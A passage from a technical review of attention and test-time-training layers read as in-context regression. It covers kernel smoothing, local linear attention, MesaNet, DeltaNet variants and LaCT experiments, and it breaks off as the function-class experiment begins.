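$$y=\sum_i\frac{\exp(k_i^\top q/\sqrt D)}{\sum_j\exp(k_j^\top q/\sqrt D)}\,v_i.$$

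A weighted average with positive weights is the constant that minimizes the weighted squared error, so softmax attention in every transformer can be read as fitting a constant by regression. It is less clear whether the average is local, because the weights depend on a dot product rather than a distance.

### Equal key lengths and query-key normalisation

Wang and colleagues connect the two through the Gaussian kernel, which splits into three factors:

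$$\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\lVert k-q\rVert^2}{2\sqrt D}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\lVert k\rVert^2}{2\sqrt D}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\lVert q\rVert^2}{2\sqrt D}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{k^\top q}{\sqrt D}\Big).$$

The factor with $\lVert q\rVert^2$ is the same for every pair, so it cancels when we divide the weights by their sum. The factor with $\lVert k\rVert^2$ cancels only if all keys have the same length. Wang and colleagues scale both keys and queries to length 1, but *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) shows that equal key lengths are enough. The query's length only affects how sharply the weights fall off.

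The keys 0, 1 and 2 show what goes wrong when keys have different lengths. Dropping the factor $\exp(-k^2)$ from the weights leaves $\exp(2kq)$, which depends only on the product of key and query.

| Query | Correct value | Average with weights $\exp(-(k-q)^2)$ | Average with weights $\exp(2kq)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.71 | 1.98 |

When the query is 1, dot-product weighting gives the key 2 about 7.4 times the weight of the key 1, even though the key 1 matches the query exactly. It does better when the query is 2, but only because the matching key is also the longest.

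Many transformers do equalise the lengths. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) scaled queries and keys to length 1 within each attention head (one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel) and multiplied their dot products by a learned number. It did this to improve machine translation. Later models adopted the technique, usually called QK-norm, because it stabilises training. *nGPT* (2024) attributes the stability to normalisation keeping every dot product within bounds. Wang and colleagues offer their derivation as the missing theoretical justification for QK-norm. It explains what a normalised layer computes, but it explains the stability less directly than *nGPT* does.

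Softmax attention needs a different scale when queries and keys have unit length. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains the usual divisor $\sqrt D$ by assuming vectors whose entries are independent with variance 1. Their dot product has variance $D$, and dividing by $\sqrt D$ reduces the variance to 1. For unit vectors, the variance is only $1/D$ before the division. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* that the usual divisor corresponds to a kernel bandwidth of $D^{1/4}$. For $D=128$ that is about 3.4, while two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart. The closest possible key would then get only 19% more weight than the farthest, so the result would be close to a plain average of the whole context. A learned scale avoids this problem. RMSNorm, the usual form of QK-norm today, also avoids it by giving each vector length $\sqrt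 D$ instead of 1, which reduces the bandwidth, measured between unit vectors, to about 0.3.

RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain after normalising, as *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes, which can make the key lengths unequal again. The gains alone do not break the identity, because applying the keys' gains to the query instead leaves the dot product unchanged, and the query may have any length. However, many language models then rotate keys and queries by angles that depend on their positions. Unequal gains generally cannot be transferred to the query across this rotation, so the identity becomes approximate. Models that compute one normalising factor for all heads together depart further from the identity. *SwiftQK* (2026) reports this layerwise form in several recent series of open language models. Layerwise normalisation fixes the length of the combined key, but the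 part belonging to a single head can still vary in length between tokens.

Several papers extend the identity to keys of unequal length. *Implicit Kernel Attention* (Song, Jung and colleagues, 2020) writes the attention weight as a Gaussian kernel times an exponential of the vectors' lengths, and interprets the second factor as the importance of each item. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* treats the extra factor as a prior probability for each key, which makes the match exact for any finite keys. But this prior is chosen to cancel the mismatch, so the exact match is not evidence that attention is local.

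Without normalisation, softmax attention is still exactly a Gaussian local average, but in a space with one more dimension. Each key gets an extra coordinate that brings its length up to that of the longest key, and the query gets a zero there. This makes all keys equally long without changing any dot product. In the example, the keys become (0, 2), (1, 1.73) and (2, 0), and the query 1 becomes (1, 0). The nearest key is now (2, 0), which is why the answer was 1.85. Because nearness in the larger space depends partly on the original key's length, results about local averages in the original key space need not apply.

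Even with normalised keys, attention uses a learned distance. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) contrasts the classical estimator, which uses plain geometric distance between inputs, with attention, which learns its measure of similarity from the outputs it has to predict. Keys and queries also come from different matrices, so a token's query need not be close to its own key. Memory Mosaics, a transformer variant, instead uses the same vector as key and query. Santos and colleagues ran their experiments on it because it implements the Nadaraya-Watson estimator explicitly, "unlike vanilla transformers".

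### A fixed matrix and a growing store of pairs

A linear layer compresses the context into its matrix and can then discard the key-value pairs. Softmax attention cannot do this because its weights depend on later queries, so it has to keep every key and value. With keys and values of dimension 128, the linear layer stores 16,384 numbers however long the text is. Softmax attention stores 256 numbers per token, so it needs more memory than the linear layer beyond 64 tokens, and 64 times as much at 4,096. It also compares each query with every stored key, so the computation for a whole text grows with the square of its length.

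In return, the dimension of the keys does not limit how many pairs softmax attention can keep separate in the way it limits linear attention. The previous section used the keys (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) with values 1 and 0, and linear attention returned 0.8 at the second key. Softmax attention returns 0.12 there if it multiplies the dot products by 10 before taking exponentials, and 0.002 if it multiplies them by 30. A large enough factor separates any number of distinct keys of equal length, even when there are far more keys than dimensions, too many for a linear map to fit.

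Wang and colleagues also derive a close variant of softmax attention from linear least squares. They replace each key with an infinitely long feature vector, chosen so that the dot product of two feature vectors is $\exp(k^\top k'/\sqrt D)$. Exact least squares on these features would need the inverse of the matrix of dot products between all pairs of keys. Dropping the inverse, as linear attention does, leaves $\sum_i v_i\exp(k_i^\top q/\sqrt D)$, which is softmax attention without its denominator. This version is unstable in training. The local-average derivation supplies the denominator, but neither derivation corrects for overlap between keys, so softmax attention relies on sharp weights to make the overlap harmless.

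### Bias at the edge of the data

The local average in the example was right at the query 1 and too low by 0.29 at the query 2. At 2, all the other keys lie on one side and have lower values, so they pull the average down. For a smooth function, the error is roughly the slope times the kernel-weighted average of the offset $k-q$. Offsets to the left and right nearly cancel inside the data but cannot cancel at the edge. At the query 2, the slope is 1 and the average offset is −0.29.

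A narrower kernel reduces the error but uses less data. Weights of $\exp(-4(k-q)^2)$ give 1.98 at the query 2, but 98% of the weight is on a single pair, so almost all the noise in that pair's value would end up in the answer. Changing the shape of the kernel does not help much either. Santos and colleagues show that several sparse forms of attention, which give some keys a weight of exactly zero, correspond to kernels that are zero beyond a certain distance $h$. One of them is the Epanechnikov kernel, whose weights are proportional to $1-\lVert k-q\rVert^2/h^2$ within that distance. With $h=1.5$ it gives 1.64 at the query 2. It ignores the key 0, but the key 1 still lowers the answer.

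Edges matter more in high dimensions. In a 64-dimensional ball, 99.9% of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius, so a point drawn uniformly is almost always near the edge. A sequence model also predicts forwards, and a new query can easily fall outside the range of the keys so far.

### Local linear attention

The classical remedy is to fit a line near the query instead of a constant. In the example, the local line passes through all three points and gives 2. Wang and colleagues wrote down this version of attention as the next step after softmax attention, but considered it practical only for the shortest sequences. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed it into a usable layer in *Local Linear Attention*.

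For a query $q$, let $z_j=k_j-q$ be the offset of key $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. The layer fits an intercept $b$ and a slope matrix $W$:

$$\min_{b,W}\;\frac12\sum_j w_j\lVert v_j-b-Wz_j\rVert^2+\frac\lambda2\lVert W\rVert_F^2.$$

At the query itself the offset is zero, so the prediction is simply $b$. Three sums over the stored pairs are enough to find it:

$$\omega=\sum_jw_j,\qquad\mu=\sum_jw_jz_j,\qquad\Sigma=\sum_jw_jz_jz_j^\top+\lambda I.$$

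Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $\omega b=\sum_jw_jv_j-W\mu$. The derivative with respect to $W$ gives $W\Sigma=\sum_jw_jv_jz_j^\top-b\mu^\top$. Multiplying the second equation by $\rho=\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ produces an expression for $W\mu$, and inserting it into the first eliminates the slope:

$$b=\sum_j\frac{w_j\,(1-z_j^\top\rho)}{\omega-\mu^\top\rho}\,v_j.$$

The answer is again a sum of values with weights that add up to 1, but the weights can now be negative. In the example, at the query 2 with $\lambda=0$, the local average gives the keys 0, 1 and 2 weights of 0.013, 0.265 and 0.721, while the local line gives them −0.015, 0.030 and 0.985. The small negative weight on the farthest key offsets the positive weight on the middle one, so the weighted average of the keys equals the query.

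Zuo and colleagues also rewrite the prediction in a form that shows its relation to linear layers:

$$b=Wq+\sum_j\frac{w_j}{\omega}\,(v_j-Wk_j).$$

The first term is a linear prediction. The second is a local average of the residuals, the parts of the values that the linear prediction misses. As the penalty $\lambda$ grows very large, $W$ goes to 0 and the formula becomes softmax attention. With a very wide kernel, the formula becomes ordinary linear regression with an intercept over the whole context. The matrix $W$ need not be optimal. In the example, the right slope is 1, but even a poor estimate of 0.5 halves the error, giving a prediction of 1.85 instead of 1.71. Zuo and colleagues therefore propose the formula as a template in which a recurrent layer that takes little compute, such as DeltaNet, could supply $W$.

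The local line can be less accurate than the local average when the values are noisy. Suppose each value in the example has independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$. At the query 2, the expected squared error is $0.085+0.59\tau^2$ for the local average and $0.97\tau^2$ for the local line. The line removes the bias but depends almost entirely on one noisy value, so it has the lower expected error only when $\tau$ is below about 0.47.

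### The error rates and their assumptions

Zuo and colleagues prove two propositions about the error as the number of pairs $n$ grows. The pairs $(X_i,Y_i)$ are independent, with $Y_i=f(X_i)+\text{noise}$, where $f$ is a fixed function, the noise averages to zero, and the inputs fill a bounded region of $d$-dimensional space. They measure the error as the expected squared error integrated over that region.

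- If $f$ is not linear over the whole region (a constant offset is allowed), the error of a single linear fit never falls below some positive constant, however many pairs there are. The error of the local average is at most of order $n^{-3/(d+3)}$.
- If $f$ is also steep enough in the direction perpendicular to the edge, along some part of the edge, the error of the local average is at least of order $n^{-3/(d+3)}$. The error of the local line is at most of order $n^{-4/(d+4)}$.

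The proofs also require a smooth boundary, a smooth input density, a twice differentiable $f$, and a symmetric kernel that is zero beyond some distance. Both local methods use the best bandwidth for each $n$.

The exponents come from the edge bias. With bandwidth $h$, the squared bias of the local average is of order $h^4$ inside the region and $h^2$ near the edge. The edge strip is about $h$ wide, so it contributes order $h^3$ in total, which is larger than the interior's $h^4$. The noise contributes $1/(nh^d)$, because about $nh^d$ pairs fall within the kernel's reach. Balancing $h^3$ against $1/(nh^d)$ gives the first rate. The local line has squared bias of order $h^4$ everywhere, which gives the second rate.

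Several of these assumptions fail for text. Successive keys are not independent, since in all but the first layer each depends on earlier tokens. There is also no obvious single function from keys to values, because the same word can have different continuations in different passages. Zuo and colleagues ran experiments in which a linear function changes from segment to segment, but the propositions do not cover that case. Finally, the bandwidth in an ordinary transformer does not shrink in the required way as the context grows, and with a fixed bandwidth the bias never disappears.

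The propositions also conflict with QK-norm. If all keys have the same length, they lie on the surface of a sphere, which has no volume in $d$-dimensional space, so they cannot have the density that the proofs assume. A full sphere has no edge, although a patch of it does. Softmax weights are also never exactly zero. A similar theorem may well hold for Gaussian weights on a sphere, but these propositions do not cover the layer for which the kernel identity is exact.

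Even if every assumption held, we could conclude little from the rates about contexts of realistic length. At $d=64$, halving the error bound takes about 5.3 million times as many pairs for the local average and 131,072 times as many for the local line. Keys may occupy far fewer dimensions than 64, which would make both figures smaller. The comparison with linear layers also depends on training, because a network can learn keys for which the target is close to linear, and a single linear fit then has little bias. The propositions identify real weaknesses of each estimator, but experiments are needed to measure how much they hurt a language model's performance.

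### Computing cost and Parallax

Local linear attention stores the same keys and values as softmax attention, but also needs a separate matrix $\Sigma$ for every query. A direct implementation on $n$ tokens takes memory of order $n^2d$ to store the offsets and $nd^2$ to store the matrices. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlashLLA, stores neither and reduces the memory to order $nd$. It avoids storing the offsets by splitting the sums over them into parts that involve only keys or only the query. It doesn't store the matrices because its iterative solver, conjugate gradients, which *MesaNet* also uses, requires only products of $\Sigma$ with a vector.

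The layer still needs much more computation than softmax attention, because the solver goes through all the keys again at each iteration. Early in a text there are too few keys to determine a slope, so the layer needs a penalty $\lambda$, which it learns to compute from the token. A large penalty turns the layer back into softmax attention, and a small one makes the solver unstable, especially in the low-precision arithmetic that modern hardware is designed for.

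Zuo, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Parallax*, removed the solver to make training on language practical. They first write local linear attention as softmax attention with a correction:

$$y=y_{\text{softmax}}-(1+\eta)\,C\rho.$$

The matrix $C$ is the covariance of values and keys under the softmax weights, and the number $\eta\ge0$ grows as the query moves away from the centre of the nearby keys. Parallax sets $\eta=0$ and replaces the solved vector $\rho$ with $W_Rx$, a learned projection of the current token. In the example, keeping the exact $\rho$ but setting $\eta=0$ gives 1.92 at the query 2, so part of the edge bias returns. A longer learned $\rho$ could make up the difference, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

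In models with 1.7 billion parameters, Parallax lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on WikiText from 18.1 to 17.1 and raised average accuracy on nine language tasks from 61.4% to 62.5%. In models with 0.6 billion parameters, it raised the average from 54.5% to 56.0%. At that size, a transformer with the same number of extra parameters reached only 54.9%, while a version of Parallax with no more attention computation than the baseline reached 55.8%, so neither the extra parameters nor the extra computation accounts for most of the gain. When generating text, the Parallax code was at least as fast as FlashAttention, a standard fast implementation of softmax attention, in every setting measured.

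These gains depended on Muon, a recent optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. With AdamW, the long-standing default, Parallax and the transformer scored 52.7% and 52.6% under one learning-rate schedule, and Parallax was slightly worse under another. When Zuo, Pai and colleagues added a learned gate to the correction, training with AdamW lowered the gate to about a quarter of full strength, whereas training with Muon opened it.

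Parallax is therefore only indirect evidence for local linear regression. The derivation led to a useful extra term, but the trained layer no longer solves for the local line, and its learned $\rho$ may serve some other purpose. The exact layer has not yet shown a gain in large-scale language training.

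## Whether a better fit inside the layer makes a better model

If a layer helps its model by memorising key-value pairs, a layer that fits those pairs better should, other things being equal, make a better model. But the model could perform well for some other reason, even if the layer's update is a step towards solving a regression problem. Testing the idea requires experiments that vary the quality of the fit and measure the effect on the model's predictions.

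### Exact least squares in language models

The best evidence that a better fit makes a better model comes from *MesaNet*, whose layer solves its regression problem almost exactly at every position. The models have about 140, 440 or 940 million parameters and were trained on 15 or 50 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public text collection, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Models of the same size differ only in their mixing layers, and each has its own tuned learning rate. The table gives results after 50 billion tokens. Perplexity is an average over six sets of text, and recall is the average accuracy on six tests of finding an answer in the prompt.

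| Mixing layer | Perplexity, 440M | Perplexity, 940M | Recall, 440M | Recall, 940M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 16.05 | 14.03 | 36.5% | 39.6% |
| DeltaNet | 16.00 | 14.05 | 35.2% | 40.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 15.79 | 13.87 | 36.0% | 39.5% |
| MesaNet | 15.67 | 13.79 | 39.3% | 41.8% |
| Softmax attention, last 1,024 tokens only | 15.88 | 13.97 | 38.2% | 40.8% |
| Softmax attention, whole context | 15.66 | 13.79 | 50.0% | 52.3% |

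Gated linear attention is the most informative comparison, because MesaNet's layer reduces to it when the solver runs for zero iterations. Apart from a learned ridge penalty, the two layers differ only in whether they correct for overlap between keys. The correction lowers perplexity by 0.38 and raises recall by 2.8 points at the smaller size, and by 0.24 and 2.2 points, respectively, at the larger.

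A better fit seems to help, but not by much. At the larger size, the transformer's recall is 12.6 points above that of gated linear attention, and the exact solver closes about a sixth of that gap. The rest of the gap probably comes from the regressor class, since no solver can make a fixed-size matrix hold as much as the full list of pairs that softmax attention keeps. The loss at different positions is consistent with this explanation, since MesaNet predicts better than the transformer until somewhat past the 512th token and worse after that.

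The advantage over other recurrent layers is also uneven. After 15 billion training tokens, the largest MesaNet scored 38.6% on recall, compared with 39.3% for Gated DeltaNet. MesaNet and DeltaNet were roughly level at finding one fact hidden in about 2,000 tokens of other text. MesaNet scored 99.5% and DeltaNet 99.3% when that text was meaningless filler, and 66.8% and 68.9% when it was essays.

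Perplexity is an imprecise measure of memory. Softmax attention limited to the last 1,024 tokens has lower perplexity than DeltaNet, although each attention layer can access at most half of the training context. *MesaNet* also includes a hybrid that replaces every other exact-regression layer with Hawk, a recurrent layer that stores a vector instead of a key-value matrix. In the smallest models, this lowered perplexity from 20.34 to 20.02 but also lowered recall from 28.2% to 26.7%.

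The solver ran for 30 iterations, though 10 would have been enough for these results. MesaNet's speed was close to Gated DeltaNet's despite the solver's extra arithmetic, because the processor spends most of its time moving data rather than calculating when a model generates text.

### The original Mesa layer

An earlier version of the layer solved least squares exactly with the recursive method, but could not train with forgetting factors. At about 400 million parameters, its perplexity on SlimPajama was about 3.2 points worse than that of the new version, MesaNet. DeltaNet also has no forgetting factor and takes only one gradient step per pair, yet it was less than 0.4 points behind MesaNet at that size. An exact fit that weighted old and new pairs equally thus made a much worse language model than a crude method that favours recent pairs, so a more accurate fit helps only if the layer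 is solving a suitable problem.

Even the successful version, MesaNet, is designed to accept some error on the stored pairs rather than bring the inner loss to zero. Its ridge penalty never falls below 0.25, so a layer that has stored a single pair, with full weight and a key of length 1, returns at most 80% of the value. After a delta-rule step of size 1, the layer would return all of it. MesaNet's solution is "optimal" for an objective that includes this penalty, and training determines how far the penalty rises above 0.25.

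### Preconditioned DeltaNet

Tumma and colleagues tested a smaller improvement in the fit. Their layers keep the delta rule but add a rough correction for overlap between keys, one coordinate at a time. The team trained 340-million-parameter models on 15 billion tokens of SlimPajama and 1-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens. The retrieval scores below are averages over five tests.

| Base layer and size | WikiText perplexity, without and with correction | Retrieval, without and with correction |
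|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, 340M | 29.04, 29.05 | 22.6%, 23.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet, 340M | 27.08, 26.86 | 24.8%, 26.2% |
| Kimi Delta Attention, 340M | 26.18, 25.98 | 25.9%, 26.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet, 1B | 18.05, 18.01 | 33.9%, 35.0% |
| Kimi Delta Attention, 1B | 17.95, 17.82 | 34.6%, 34.9% |

As with MesaNet, the correction raises the average retrieval score in every pair and barely changes perplexity on ordinary text. Results on individual tests vary more. On FDA, which tests the extraction of facts from long documents, the correction lowered the score of the 1-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet from 19.7% to 18.3%. The corrected Gated DeltaNet trains more than 20% faster than MesaNet.

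It is less clear that the gain comes from a more accurate regression. The form of the correction closest to the least-squares derivation trained less well, so Tumma and colleagues replaced it with one that has learned decay, a learned offset and fixed limits. They also suggest that retrieval improves for a different reason, which is that the corrected layer writes with a different key from the one it reads with and so has an extra way to control how much of an old association each write removes. A model could benefit from this control even if the overall fit to its stored pairs did not improve.

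### Small neural networks as regressors

A linear map limits what any solver can achieve, so designers have also tried larger regressor classes. In 2024, Yu Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training (TTT) layers, whose memory can be a small neural network. For each new pair or group of pairs, the layer takes a gradient step on this network's weights, called the fast weights, and then passes the query through the updated network. The best fit has no exact formula, so the result depends on the number and size of the steps and on the starting weights, which are learned in ordinary training.

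Titans adds momentum, so each step partly continues the previous ones. LaCT processes large chunks of text at once, which suits graphics processors. It also orthogonalises each gradient, making its main directions equally strong, as the Muon optimiser does in ordinary training. ViTTT is a related design for images.

LaCT and ViTTT use the inner loss $-v^\top m(k)$ instead of squared error. This is the negative dot product of the stored value and the layer's output, the agreement objective that Irie and Gershman gave for linear attention. This loss has no minimum, so it can keep falling while the output moves away from the stored value. If the stored value is 1, outputs of 1, 2 and 3 give losses of −1, −2 and −3, although only the first output is correct. LaCT rescales its weights after each update, which stops them from growing without limit, but the loss still does not measure accuracy.

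### Gradient ascent, and keys in place of queries

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, argue that layers of this kind do not work by memorising pairs. They ran pretrained models with more inner gradient steps at inference than the models had used in training. The inner loss fell, but the results became steadily worse in language modelling and in view synthesis, where a model draws a scene from a new viewpoint.

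They then changed the layer itself. In one variant, which they retrained from scratch, the layer performs gradient ascent, so each update increases the inner loss. In another, it evaluates its network at the key instead of the query. They also removed LaCT's and ViTTT's special components one after another until only linear attention was left. The language model has 760 million parameters, the view-synthesis model 114 million, and the image classifier 90 million. PSNR measures how closely a generated picture matches the real one, in decibels.

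| Variant | Language, perplexity (lower is better) | View synthesis, PSNR (higher is better) | Image classification, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |
| Reduced to linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

Writing pairs with the wrong sign or looking them up with the wrong vector did no serious damage, though it should have if the layer were a store of pairs. Liu and colleagues also plotted the keys and queries of a trained LaCT model and found that they occupy clearly different regions, so the layer evaluates its network on queries unlike the keys it was fitted to.

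### The theorem

To explain these results, Liu and colleagues rewrite the layer. Their theorem covers any fast-weight network whose last layer is linear and has no constant term. Write the network as $m(x)=M\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for all the layers before the last matrix $M$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the inner loss with respect to $M$ is an outer product of two vectors, the gradient with respect to the network's output and the hidden vector $\phi(k)$. A gradient step with step size $\eta$ therefore adds an outer product to the matrix:

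$$M_t=M_{t-1}+g_t\,\phi_{t-1}(k_t)^\top,\qquad g_t=-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial m(k_t)}.$$

The subscript on $\phi$ is there because the hidden layers change as well. Adding up all the steps and applying the result to a query gives

$$y_t=M_0\,\phi_t(q_t)+\sum_{i=1}^{t}g_i\,\big(\phi_{i-1}(k_i)^\top\phi_t(q_t)\big).$$

The sum has the form of linear attention, with $\phi_{i-1}(k_i)$ as the key, $\phi_t(q_t)$ as the query and $g_i$ as the value. Momentum only multiplies each $g_i$ by a number. For the dot-product loss, $g_i$ is $\eta v_i$.

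"Linear attention" has a broad meaning here, because $g_i$ may depend on everything the layer has stored so far. With squared error, $g_i$ is $\eta\,(v_i-m_{i-1}(k_i))$, the step size times the memory's current error, so the delta rule, an error-correcting memory, is also linear attention in the theorem's sense. In the earlier example with keys (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and values 1 and 0, the delta rule's effective values are 1 and −0.8. Multiplying each by its key and summing gives the same matrix as before, (0.36, −0.48).

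An earlier section showed that ordinary linear attention is itself one gradient step on a least-squares problem, so the theorem does not contradict the claim that the update can be written as regression. Liu and colleagues mainly dispute the stronger claim that the models succeed because the regression is accurate, and only their experiments provide evidence about it.

The theorem also doesn't fit LaCT exactly. LaCT orthogonalises its accumulated gradient, and Liu and colleagues write the result as a sum of separately orthogonalised products, one per token. Orthogonalisation isn't linear, so it can't generally be split up this way.

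### What the experiments can rule out

With the dot-product loss, the gradient is proportional to the value, so replacing every $v$ by $-v$ reverses the gradient in every layer, including the hidden ones. Gradient ascent on the pair $(k,v)$ is therefore the same as gradient descent on the pair $(k,-v)$. Since the layer computes its values as $v=W_Vx$, training can recover the original layer just by flipping the sign of $W_V$. This also holds with momentum and orthogonalisation, because both change sign with the gradient.

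This explains Liu and colleagues' remark that the model absorbs the sign flip, but it also weakens their conclusion. Before training, the entries of $W_V$ are random and normally as likely to be negative as positive. As long as the values are a plain linear projection, retraining with gradient ascent is therefore equivalent to training the original model again from a different random start. A layer that stores negated values is just as good a memory, so the experiment would give the same result whether or not the layer works as a memory. If so, the difference between 16.43 and 16.19 is variation between two runs of one model, and the equally small gain from using keys as queries may also be chance.

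The test would be harder to pass with squared error. Under the delta rule with a key of length 1, each presentation of a pair multiplies the error on it by $1-\beta$. Gradient ascent multiplies the error by $1+\beta$ instead, and flipping the sign of the values cannot undo this. With $\beta=0.5$, ten presentations make the error about 58 times as large. A DeltaNet retrained with ascent would have to avoid this growth, for instance by learning tiny step sizes. If it still did as well as the original, that would be strong evidence that error correction is unnecessary. Both designs that Liu and colleagues tested use the dot-product loss, so their results don't settle whether error correction is needed under squared error. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, a 2026 NeurIPS workshop paper, has since addressed error correction in trained layers.

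Liu and colleagues point out a different weakness in the experiment with extra inner steps. The rest of the network learned to use the layer's output after a certain number of steps. Extra steps change that output, and the later layers have had no chance to adapt, so the results would get worse even if the layer were a perfectly good memory. With a dot-product loss, the extra steps may not have improved the fit either.

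*MesaNet* includes the reverse experiment. In a model trained with 30 solver iterations, using fewer at inference raised the loss, mainly late in the sequence. This alone is no stronger as evidence for memorisation than the extra steps are as evidence against it, because both tests depart from the training conditions. Retraining with fewer iterations avoids that mismatch. Models of about 400 million parameters trained this way had only slightly higher loss until the number of iterations fell below 10, and at 5 the loss was substantially higher. This suggests that the fit has to be reasonably good, but that improving it further helps little. Some of the increase in loss may instead come from the training gradients, because the method for computing them also assumes that the solver has converged. A similar test for the delta rule could use DeltaProduct, which *Depth Memory* describes as a layer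 that takes several gradient steps per token.

Using keys in place of queries is not a clear refutation either, because Memory Mosaics, which the previous section described as an explicit local-averaging memory, also uses one vector as both key and query. But the result is a problem for the idea that a perfect fit is best. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the layer reads after it has written the current pair, so with $q_t=k_t$ a perfect memory would return $v_t$, the current token's own value, and nothing from the context. Any useful information such a layer provides about earlier tokens must come from its imperfect fit, through the overlap between the current key and older ones.

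The separation between keys and queries is harder to interpret. A network fitted to one region can behave unpredictably in another, which is evidence against simple lookup in LaCT. A linear map is less sensitive to the separation, because what it learns in one region determines its output everywhere along the same directions. The plots also used t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours together but does not preserve larger distances.

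### Simplifying the layer

Liu and colleagues' step-by-step reduction of LaCT is better evidence for their view than the sign flip, because it changes what the layer can fit. Their best language model updates only the last matrix of the fast-weight network while processing the context. It reached a perplexity of 15.93, against 16.43 for the original, which updates the whole network. The more flexible regressor did worse, and the gap was about twice that between the original and gradient-ascent models.

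Replacing the small network with a single linear map then barely changed the language model's perplexity, which went from 16.31 to 16.23. In view synthesis, the same change lowered PSNR from 25.93 to 25.71, so the network helped somewhat there. The last step, which removed orthogonalisation, hurt the language model most, raising perplexity from 15.97 to 16.80. Orthogonalisation fits the linear-attention description less well than any other part of LaCT, and it has no obvious role in an account based on memorising pairs either.

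The simpler layers were much faster. Updating only the last matrix raised the layer's inference speed from 4.3 million to 10.6 million tokens per second. Without weight normalisation, the layer can also process many positions in parallel, which raised the speed to 30 million.

These comparisons are better evidence about perplexity than about memory. LaCT's language model also contains softmax attention over nearby tokens, which can provide much of the information needed to predict the next word. In the *MesaNet* experiments, layers with clearly different recall had nearly the same perplexity, and the same could be true here. Recall tests on the simplified variants would show whether the small network and the updates to its hidden layers help the model retrieve facts from earlier in the context. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans, which satisfies the conditions of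 the theorem, but they did not test it.

The theorem and these experiments concern layers whose inner loss compares values with outputs. Some other test-time training methods adjust fast weights using the model's actual task, such as predicting the next token. Their inner loss measures prediction error directly, so whether it is the right thing to minimise is a different question.

### Training the memory with delayed questions

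A model can also make better use of a memory without changing its update rule, because ordinary training determines which keys and values the layer receives, how strongly it writes them, and how later layers use the output. The usual training signal, next-token prediction, gives little reward for keeping a fact that will matter only thousands of tokens later.

In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, Kim and Kothari (2026) add a training signal for this. They use TextWorld, a simulator for text adventure games, to produce long streams of events. In one example, someone puts a key in a pantry and later moves it to a bedroom. After at least 4,096 more tokens and at least 16 other changes, they ask the model where the key is. The correct answer is "bedroom", so the model has to replace the old fact as well as keep the new one. They put the question and answer on a side branch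 and then discard it, so neither becomes part of the event stream.

They briefly trained existing models further, either on the events alone or on the events and the questions. They then tested the models on BABILong, which has simple reasoning problems hidden in long texts, and on RULER tests that require finding one hidden fact.

| Model | BABILong, events only | BABILong, with questions | RULER, events only | RULER, with questions |
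|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT, 760M | 25.6% | 31.1% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3B | 21.2% | 22.5% | 80.2% | 83.5% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B | 22.6% | 27.2% | 68.8% | 75.8% |

RWKV-7 uses a more general form of the delta rule, and its scores come from different test sets, so only the comparison within its row is meaningful. The uncertainty interval for DeltaNet's BABILong gain includes zero, and its results on other tasks were mixed. On texts of about 4,000 tokens, its score for tracking variables rose from 8.0% to 22.4%, but its score for retrieving several values at once fell from 20.0% to 14.5%.

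The gains show that factors outside the update rule limit these memories, but not that the delay itself helps. The added questions also teach a model how to answer briefly and when to stop, and both affect the test scores. Kim and Kothari report mixed results from experiments that varied when the question came, and they trained each model only once. They also describe a related method, ReFINE, which uses reinforcement learning to train LaCT and DeltaNet to predict whole sequences of upcoming tokens.

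Designers can also change which parts of the network use the memory. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) lets several layers share one set of fast weights instead of giving each layer its own. This improved language modelling and view synthesis with the same amount of memory or less, and the trained models relied on information that one layer wrote and another read. In such a model, a single layer's error on its own pairs is an even less complete guide to performance, because other layers also query the shared memory.

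## What trained transformers can learn from examples in the prompt

The layer comparisons so far used ordinary text, where nobody knows which function, if any, the model should infer from its context. Garg and colleagues avoided this problem by generating every prompt from a known function, and most later tests of whether a trained model performs regression use some version of their experiment.

### The function-class experiment

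For linear functions, the experiment has four steps.

1. Draw a weight vector $w$ of 20 numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. The function is $f(x)=w^\top x$.
2. Draw 41 inputs from the same distribution and compute their outputs, without noise.
3. Arrange the pairs as one sequence, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, and have the network predict the output at each input from the earlier pairs.
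4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the average squared error, and start again with a new function.

Each training prompt therefore contains 41 regression problems, one for each number of examples from 0 to 40. The network was a small GPT-2-type transformer with 12 layers, 8 attention heads and 9.5 million parameters. It never processed any text. It trained on 32 million different functions over 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each. Garg and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the network on new functions.

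Training started with an easier version of the task, in which only 5 of the 20 input coordinates varied and each prompt had 11 pairs. Every 2,000 steps, one more coordinate varied and each prompt had two more pairs. This schedule often made training about four times faster. Without it, the error barely fell in 500,000 steps for functions of 50 variables.

### Linear functions

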